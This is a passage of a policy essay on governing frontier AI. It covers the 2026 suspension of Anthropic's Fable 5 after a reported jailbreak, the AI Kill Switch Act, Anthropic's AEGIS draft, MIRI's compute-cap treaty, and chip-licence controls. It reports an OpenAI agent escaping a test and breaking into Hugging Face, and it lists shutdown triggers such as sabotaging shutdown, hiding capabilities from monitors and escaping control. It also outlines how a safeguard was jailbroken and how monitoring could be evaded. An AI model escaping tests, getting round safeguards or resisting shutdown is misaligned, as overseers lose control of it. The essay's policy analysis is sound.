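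The order's worldwide reach was another difficulty. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. On 18 June, six days after the shutdown, four House members from both parties wrote to him asking for the factual basis of the order. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies, which criteria it would use to lift the order, and who would decide. These questions are close to the design questions above.

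Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government withdrew the order a week later, which made the lawsuit largely moot.

### What the jailbreak proved

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's version on X the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable from the full powers of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was plainly serious.

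Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the same jailbreak as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. After two weeks of further tests, Anthropic reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

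These are the company's own tests, and it had a strong interest in the result, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, also reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

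The administration's treatment of other models makes its case harder to accept. One official told Axios that rival models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. But Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, recalls in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that Sacks had weeks earlier described GPT-5.5 as similar to Mythos in capability and praised OpenAI for releasing it widely.

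The government still had a reasonable worry. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from accessing a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic had also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official could treat a small breach as a warning of a larger one. Anthropic replied that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, that it relied on several layers of defence, and that the government's standard would halt almost all new frontier releases. The government's case therefore depends largely on whether a narrow bypass makes a universal one more likely. A few flaws that weaker models can also find are poor evidence of that, and testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable before its release without finding a universal jailbreak.

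### How the order ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were few and vetted.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and public access to Fable returned the next day. The withdrawal came 18 days after the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

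By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It had also promised the government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick had already cited the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" in the letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He thus negotiated with one company much of what Congress was considering for the whole industry.

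The company also proposed a scale for jailbreaks, which would give governments a shared standard for when to act. The scale would rate each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. A regulator might reasonably want to set the cut-off for action itself, since these companies also sell AI models.

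### Customers and foreign governments

Anyone using Fable when access ended got an error message. New conversations ran on the customer's default model or on an older one, Opus 4.8, and businesses that had built Fable into their software had to switch to another model, according to 9to5Mac. The availability of other models reduced the disruption, but a company whose product depended on abilities that only Fable had would have had no substitute.

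Foreign users had more to worry about, because the order was aimed at them. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that they must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and somewhat less capable domestic or open-source ones, many of them Chinese. He notes that the United States had been trying to get its allies to rely on American technology.

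Competitors took advantage of this within days. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and promoted it as offering access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Chinese technology, and a Japanese laboratory advertised one free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these announcements responses to the ban. The marketing may have been, but training a frontier model takes much longer than a few days. According to their figures, Chinese open-weight models had already risen from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to a majority in 2026, so the suspension probably sped up a shift that was well under way.

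### Proof that a model can be stopped, or a warning

Some people who fear superintelligence welcomed the order despite its flaws. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira said the government had acted "like a clown show" and from bad motives. He was still glad, because nobody could any longer call stopping an AI model politically unimaginable.

Shapira is right that an order can stop a model in less than five hours. But this case was easy because the company was American, obeyed the order, and ran the model on servers that it or its partners controlled. The same order could not have recalled a model with public weights or stopped a Chinese developer. It also did not pause AI development as a whole, since rival laboratories kept working. Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* that the problem was the general rise in capabilities, which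 no action against a single model could address.

Transformer supported government oversight of dangerous models but called this the worst version of a licensing system. Officials had acted after the release, without agreed thresholds or a formal test, against a company they were known to dislike. Ball argued similarly, using the Food and Drug Administration as a comparison. The agency can refuse a medicine only for reasons set out in statute and must explain the refusal in writing, and the company can appeal. The Free Press reported that Ball announced a move to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, shortly after the order. His criticism doesn't obviously serve his new employer, though, because the same power could stop OpenAI's models.

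On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested the restriction, which it called a short-term step. An official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post Lutnick wrote when the controls on Fable ended, in which he said his department had worked to "analyze and approve" the model. Ten days before the June order, the president had signed an executive order disclaiming any mandatory licence, but within a month a stop power without published criteria had produced something close to one.

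### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the House letter to Lutnick, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with his Republican colleague Nathaniel Moran on 23 July. The bill combines a standing duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism with a power to order its use.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if their developer or operator earns at least $500 million a year from them and offers them to others through a hosted service or something similar. A company that only publishes weights for download would probably fall outside it. Covered companies would have to be able to cut off a single user, end all access or shut the system down. The bill would also require the Homeland Security Secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its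 capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version. This partly addresses the concern in TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that a shutdown could disrupt businesses relying on the model.

The secretary could give an emergency order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. There are four kinds:

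- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

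The last of these could cover a great deal, because AI systems often misread what their operators want and the bill doesn't specify how serious the unintended goal has to be. An official looking for a reason to stop a model could probably find one, although the order must be proportionate to the incident.

None of this counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The exception protects companies that test their models thoroughly, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that escapes from a test. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face after such an escape, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) links the bill's introduction to the disclosure of that break-in. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government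 could argue that the exception ended when the agent got out. OpenAI could reply that the intrusion was part of the test. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence saying that harm outside the test environment always counts.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. The secretary would have five days to answer, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no criteria for lifting it, so a company could lose months of business before a court decided the case. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

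### Anthropic's policy framework and the AEGIS draft

Shortly before the suspension, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out several options. If a developer skipped a required evaluation, or an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, an agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court, forbid it to rely on its own assessment of the risk, and require it to treat equally capable models alike. The framework also suggests that in an imminent emergency, officials might act before going to court, with their order lapsing after a set period unless a court upholds it.

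The draft bill that the company circulated in October, known as AEGIS, sets stricter conditions for stopping a model. As the last section described, the Commerce Department would need a court order, and the model would have to pose a risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the danger must be imminent, and that independent evaluators who find one would have 72 hours to tell the department. Developers could pay these evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

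CSIS found that American frontier AI bills generally use these figures, defining a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. In a disclosure law such as California's, the definition determines which risks a company has to plan for. But AEGIS uses the same figures to determine whether the government can stop a model at all, and a much smaller disaster might seem reason enough to stop one.

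Anthropic told Reuters that the draft represents the proposals in its framework, but the two differ in ways that favour the company. Under the framework's options, a missing evaluation could be enough to block a release, whereas the draft requires an imminent catastrophe. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. The framework said Congress should do this only if it enacted rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Anthropic had lost the use of its best models for nearly three weeks, soon after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion and while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It has an obvious interest in a law that would stop a secretary from blocking its models by letter again.

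Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other laboratories had done. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would also let the government block a deployment.

### Both proposals on the facts of June

| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | AEGIS draft |
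| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models | An incident that has already occurred | Imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Evidence | Verbal only, according to Anthropic | The secretary's finding, with a report to Congress after the order | Enough to persuade the judge |
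| Time to shutdown | Under five hours from the letter | As soon as practicable after the order | Depends on the court |
| Chance to object | A lawsuit after the shutdown | A petition and an appeal after the order | A court hearing |

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have allowed the June shutdown. Nobody had reported any harm from the jailbreak, and Amazon's researchers had found it while testing the model. An official might have argued that a jailbroken Fable was pursuing a goal that Anthropic did not intend, but the exception for testing would have been a strong defence. If the secretary had still made that argument, the order would have taken effect immediately. The secretary would have answered Anthropic within a week, but a court ruling might have come long after the 18 days that the real order lasted.

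Under AEGIS, the department would have had to persuade a judge that Fable posed an imminent risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack. It would have struggled, because its evidence was a handful of flaws that weaker models could also find. The models would most likely have stayed online while Anthropic repaired the classifier. On the evidence now public, that would have been the better outcome.

The comparison would change if Amazon had instead found a universal jailbreak that gave anyone the full powers of Mythos. The Kill Switch Act would still have been hard to use until someone did serious damage. AEGIS could have applied, but only after the department had prepared a case and found a judge to hear it. Federal judges can grant temporary orders within a day in urgent cases, so the delay could be short, but a published technique could reach many attackers in that time. Export controls took an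 afternoon to impose. The framework's option of a short order that lapses unless a court approves it would suit this case best, because officials could act as fast as Lutnick did but would have to defend the decision in court within days.

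## A global authority over AI development

The June order applied to only one American company, but a global shutdown power would also have to stop developers whose governments wanted them to continue. A law alone would not create that power, because someone would first have to find the chips those developers use to train their models.

The most detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research distinguishes an "off switch" from a "halt". The off switch is the technology, laws and institutions that would let humanity shut down dangerous AI projects and check that nobody was continuing in secret. The halt is a decision to use the off switch, probably for a long moratorium on frontier development. Governments could build the off switch before agreeing on a halt, and MIRI thinks building it should be uncontroversial because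 it only gives them the option to stop.

That understates what the option would require. A country that wanted only the ability to halt AI development would still have to register its chips and let a rival's inspectors into its data centres, perhaps years before anyone decided to halt it.

MIRI considers and rejects three alternatives. If the United States raced to build superintelligence first, it might lose control of the system, and other powers might attack to stop it from winning. If governments left development to the companies, nothing would address loss of control. Countries could also hold one another back by threatening sabotage, but they would need to know how far each rival had got, and the threats could lead to war.

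### MIRI's draft treaty

The proposal *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* appeared in 2023. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues went much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), writing out fifteen articles with specific numbers, which they describe as best guesses.

The treaty would divide authority between an Executive Council and a technical body below it. The Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and the technical body would run the system from day to day. The technical body's director could tighten a limit at once in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries agreed to keep it.

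Scher and colleagues would start by having governments locate the chips. Governments would require owners to report them, then check the reports against manufacturers' sales records, satellite images, electricity use and interviews with data-centre technicians. The unit of measurement is the H100, an Nvidia chip that draws about as much power as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of H100s is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a small city.

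Owners would then have 120 days to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and house it in a declared facility. They could keep their chips and use them remotely. Each country would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Monitoring would begin on the first day at the largest sites and by the tenth day at those with more than 1,000 chips. An appendix allows two years for finding clusters of between 16 and 100 chips, so the 120-day deadline is optimistic if owners don't declare them.

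The treaty then limits training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are very low, with the ban starting at a tenth of the training compute that triggers the European Union's heaviest duties. In the middle band, developers would need a training licence, which either country could refuse. They would also have to hand over their code and data for review and use only techniques from an approved list. The treaty would restrict development, but most of today's AI services would keep running because people could go on using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

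Inspectors also have to check what the registered chips are doing. They could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would hinder training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors could not be confident about what a facility's chips were doing, the facility would have to power them down.

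The two countries could halt development altogether by lowering the thresholds or ordering the technical body to pause every approved run. The treaty provides for sanctions against a state that disobeyed, and then for "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

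The treaty's weakest point is its rule for inspecting undeclared sites. Once the council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. But approval requires consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil. To compensate, the treaty lets both countries run independent intelligence operations and gives them all of the technical body's information. Sensitive sites may also give foreign inspectors less access, and a military data centre is an obvious place for a secret project.

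### Chips that need permission to run

Inspectors would have less to do if chips had built-in controls that enforced the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines such controls with a worldwide chip registry, identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power, and legal limits on who may make or buy advanced chips.

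A metered licence is the closest thing to an off switch. Each licence lets a chip perform a set number of operations, which the chip counts as it works. When it reaches the limit, the chip stops or slows drastically until its owner enters a new licence from the authority. The owner can deliver the licence on a physical device, so the method works even in a data centre with no internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate later in a similar way.

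If a developer needs 90 days to train a model and the authority issues licences worth 30 days of full use, the developer will need two renewals. The authority can stop the run by withholding the next renewal, and the chips will stop within a month without anyone entering the building.

The meter counts operations without showing what they were for, so an authority that refused all licence renewals would also cut off hospitals and businesses that were only running existing models. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that manufacturers could add meters to existing chips through a software update after less than a year of research, but a well-funded owner might disable the meter or forge a licence. Tamper-proof hardware would be much harder to defeat but would take several years to develop.

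Other hardware controls have gaps too. A cap on each chip's total operations would not stop a developer from splitting one large run into many small ones. Limits on the connections between chips are becoming less effective because Google DeepMind has shown that developers can train large models over links about a hundred times slower than they used to need. Chips could encrypt a model so that nobody can release it without a key from the authority, but the company that trained it could still misuse it internally.

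Scher and colleagues think that secure monitoring hardware needs two to five more years of development, and that retrofitting it to chips already in use could then take one or two years if the authorities knew where the chips were. Their treaty therefore begins with inspectors and registers.

### How quickly a training limit goes out of date

A limit on training compute assumes that dangerous models need a lot of it. The following example shows how long that might remain true.

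Suppose that a developer trains a model over ninety days using 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's law applies. Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, to allow for time lost in moving data. Each chip would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in ninety days, so the developer would need about 32,000 chips. An intelligence agency should be able to find a cluster of that size.

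Better algorithms and training data reduce the number of operations needed to reach the same level of ability. If developers become three times as efficient every year, they will need about 10,700 chips after one year, 3,600 after two and 1,200 after three. After seven years they will need 15, too few to require registration under MIRI's treaty. This example assumes that chips don't get faster, and the numbers would fall sooner if they did.

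Scher and colleagues use a rate of three times a year, but other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a factor of two to six. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about three, based on the falling price of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece that surveys the evidence, gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measures how quickly the cheapest model at a given level of ability gets cheaper.

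| Years from now | Chips needed at 2× a year | At 3× | At 10× | At 60× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 16,000 | 10,700 | 3,200 | 540 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 3,600 | 320 | 9 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 32 | Under 1 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 130 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| 7 | 250 | 15 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

So a threefold improvement each year is a reasonable assumption, but towards the low end of current estimates. The difference matters because Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think the search could become very difficult below 100. At the threefold rate, a little over five years would pass before a developer could train the model in our example on fewer than 100 chips. At a tenfold rate, it would be two and a half years.

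MIRI's ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of what our model needs. If efficiency triples every year, a developer could train an equally capable model within that limit after about four years. If efficiency instead rises tenfold every year, it would take two years.

There is some reason to hope that progress would slow under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a few innovations account for most of the measured gains, and that they help much more when developers use more compute. If nobody could train larger models, the gains might shrink. But the experiments behind this finding were very small, and Epoch AI points out that it relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data, which a cap on compute would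 not restrict.

MIRI therefore proposes restricting research as well. The treaty would ban work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, while allowing research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so this is more feasible than it may sound. But international inspectors would also have to oversee some ordinary computer science, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that tracking human researchers will achieve much less once AI systems can do the research themselves.

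### The Baruch Plan and the agency that followed it

The closest precedent for a world authority over a dangerous technology is the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations for the United States in June 1946. It would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage all nuclear activities that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mines, and to license and inspect all other nuclear activities. The idea came from an American report published three months earlier, which argued that inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear programmes. If only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, finding one in national hands would be enough to prove a violation.

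The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to stop making them and dispose of its stock, but only once the system of control was working. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons, then discuss controls. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto or accept such intrusive control of its economy. Under the American plan, it would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet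 Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has far less power. It neither owns nor licenses reactors. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from civilian use, and it can report a violation to the Security Council, where the permanent members can still veto action. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed the five existing nuclear powers to keep their weapons, so the states with the most dangerous programmes accepted the fewest restrictions.

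People who call for "an IAEA for AI" often want something closer to Baruch's authority. The body that OpenAI suggested in 2023 could have restricted deployment, whereas the IAEA cannot shut down a reactor. MIRI's treaty resembles the Baruch Plan in requiring prior permission for anything dangerous, but it leaves the chips in private hands and gives both leading powers a veto. The veto removes one of the Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan but makes it harder to act against either power.

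The problem of sequence would remain. A halt would leave each country with the models it already had, so China might see it as a way to preserve an American lead, which is how the Soviet Union saw Baruch's offer. American officials might worry instead about losing that lead, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty gives it up.

### What could escape

The strongest practical argument against a global authority is that the United States and China, its two indispensable members, do not want it. Scher and colleagues concede that neither country was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. Each would have to expose secret facilities to the other, and neither could be sure that the other had declared everything. Barnett adds that a state expecting a ban has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand.

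Without broad agreement, some of the dangerous activity would move abroad, go underground or slip below the thresholds (leakage). The lag between countries roughly indicates how much time a partial halt would gain. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, still trail the leading closed ones by only months.

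These lags may understate how long a follower would take to overtake a leader that had stopped, because catching up is easier than moving ahead. This is partly because followers can use distillation to train on a stronger model's answers. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the computation. But once followers matched the halted leader, they would have no stronger model to distil, so a six-month lag might mean more than six months before anyone went further.

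Distillation and open weights are more serious problems for models that already exist, and no treaty can recall open weights. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy of a model has been deleted. An authority would therefore have to stop a dangerous model before its training finished. After that, it would need to watch small clusters everywhere, which is far harder.

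This makes timing difficult because forecasts of a model's abilities are so unreliable. Barnett concludes that governments should begin tracking chips now, since they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. His advice makes sense even for people who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary, because most of his measures are much less burdensome than a halt and expire unless governments renew them. His argument is less persuasive as a case for restricting research today.

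A government might also cheat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calculates that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the company that owns them. Many of the others are probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. Our example needed 32,000, or roughly 3% of those. The missing chips are not all in one place, and the study considers a site with the power of 100,000 H100s difficult to hide, but it cannot rule out that one exists.

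Smaller sites are a bigger worry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each if it already had the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s had been smuggled into China by late 2025. A state could also connect several hidden clusters, since distributed training no longer needs such fast links.

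### Reasons it might work

Chips also provide the best argument that control is possible, because so few companies can make the advanced ones. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three firms dominate the specialised memory. Inspectors at a few factories could record nearly every new AI chip before it was sold. China is developing its own supply chain, so this advantage may not last, but a new manufacturing process usually takes many years to mature.

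Taiwan's status would complicate any treaty that included China, but there is a workable precedent. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A state that cheated by running a secret project would need engineers, suppliers and technicians as well as hardware, and any of these people might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work if the state split its project among many small clusters, where satellite images would be of little use. Using more sites may also increase the number of people who know about the project. MIRI's treaty would offer informants and their families asylum.

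Governments also have a selfish reason to cooperate. If they came to believe that a superintelligent system might escape everyone's control, winning the race would no longer be worth much, and each would want its rival to stop even if it had to stop too. This is the main difference from nuclear weapons, which a country could build and expect to keep under its command. The shared interest disappears if only one of the US and Chinese governments thinks superintelligence is controllable.

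Rivals have accepted intrusive inspection before. After decades of hostility, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1991 START treaty to remove thousands of warheads from deployment and let each other's inspectors into missile bases. Rivals have also made useful agreements when they couldn't check everything. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect, but it still ended most testing in the atmosphere. Most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 191 parties, by MIRI's count, have never acquired nuclear weapons, although India, Pakistan and Israel did so outside the treaty and North Korea did so after leaving it.

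These precedents support some versions of a global authority much better than others. Arms control can tolerate a little cheating, because a few hidden warheads do not greatly change the balance between two countries with thousands. MIRI thinks that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so its treaty would have to succeed every time, a standard that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with four failures, has not met.

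The threat of force does not close this gap. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent for their Protective Actions, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Bombing a Chinese or American data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent, and each government would know the other was reluctant to try.

A more modest agreement looks achievable if the United States and China want it. They could count new chips at the factory, declare their large data centres and limit the biggest training runs for several years, with a fair chance of detecting serious violations. Such an agreement would slow the most expensive projects and give governments time to respond. It could not guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous model, and it would steadily weaken as training became more efficient.

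### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

Recent diplomacy has been much less ambitious than the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. They describe stages by which countries might work towards it, starting with declarations and voluntary exchange of information. The United States and China would then give each other advance notice of large training runs, and only later accept binding limits. The two main initiatives of November 2026 belong at the start of this sequence.

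On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted talks among about fifty participants that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, a public collection of non-sensitive results, and better warnings about serious incidents. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

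Developers also pledged to create ways to interrupt their own models. Each company would control its own mechanism, and no outside body could order its use. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

The first states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Neither the United States nor China was among them, though the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Japan's prime minister, who also took part, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

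Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to establish a framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with credible independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. In 2023 he had backed an international body for AI similar to the IAEA, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) records. His new request was more cautious. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that it covered comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from incidents, and that he did not assume one model would suit every country.

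Even this may take longer than he hoped. The call issued at the end of the summit, quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, was only for member states to "begin discussions", and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The UN could hold those discussions in its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which it launched in 2025 along with plans for a scientific panel of 40 experts. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems* presents the panel as a future early warning system, but neither body can inspect a data centre or order a developer to stop.

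Neither initiative requires anyone to count chips, so they do little to prepare for a halt. Common tests and incident reports would still be useful, because governments that disagree about the danger need some shared evidence before they can agree on limits. Macron made the boldest suggestion in Bridgetown. In a video message, he said that 18 heads of state and government had now signed the Paris Call and that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. A few large economies could impose that condition without waiting for a world authority or for the agreement of Washington and Beijing.

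## Polycentric and iterative governance

Macron suggested in Bridgetown that companies should have to accept common principles to gain access to markets, which would leave each government in charge of its own market. Many people who distrust a single authority over AI want a similar arrangement, in which regulators stay independent but respond to one another. The theory behind this predates the debate about AI and requires more than a large number of regulators.

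### The Ostroms' theory

American reformers in the 1950s thought it wasteful that one metropolitan area could contain hundreds of overlapping municipalities, school boards and water districts. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren answered them in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They called such an area polycentric if it had many formally independent centres of decision-making. They argued that whether the centres worked as a system had to be established case by case, and depended on whether they competed, made contracts with one another, and took their conflicts to courts or other central bodies.

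The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife, tested this on police forces. In the early 1970s she and her students compared Indianapolis neighbourhoods patrolled by the large city force with similar neighbourhoods just outside that had their own small departments. The small departments provided service that was as good or better. In later studies of other cities, she found that specialised work, such as running a crime laboratory, benefited from a larger scale. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she turned to fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems managed by their users. The arrangements that lasted usually had good monitoring, penalties that rose with repeated violations, and cheap ways to settle disputes.

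On this theory, a body counts as a centre only if it can make and enforce its own decisions. The centres' powers should also overlap, so that one can act where another fails, and the centres have to learn from each other's results.

Deregulation fails this test because it removes authority without giving it to anyone else. Self-regulation also fails because companies write and police their own rules, and no independent body can make them comply. Fragmentation is easier to confuse with polycentric governance because it also involves many real authorities, but they ignore one another. If an audit in Illinois showed that a company's safeguards were poor, and officials in California and New York never looked at the audit, the three states would have a fragmented system.

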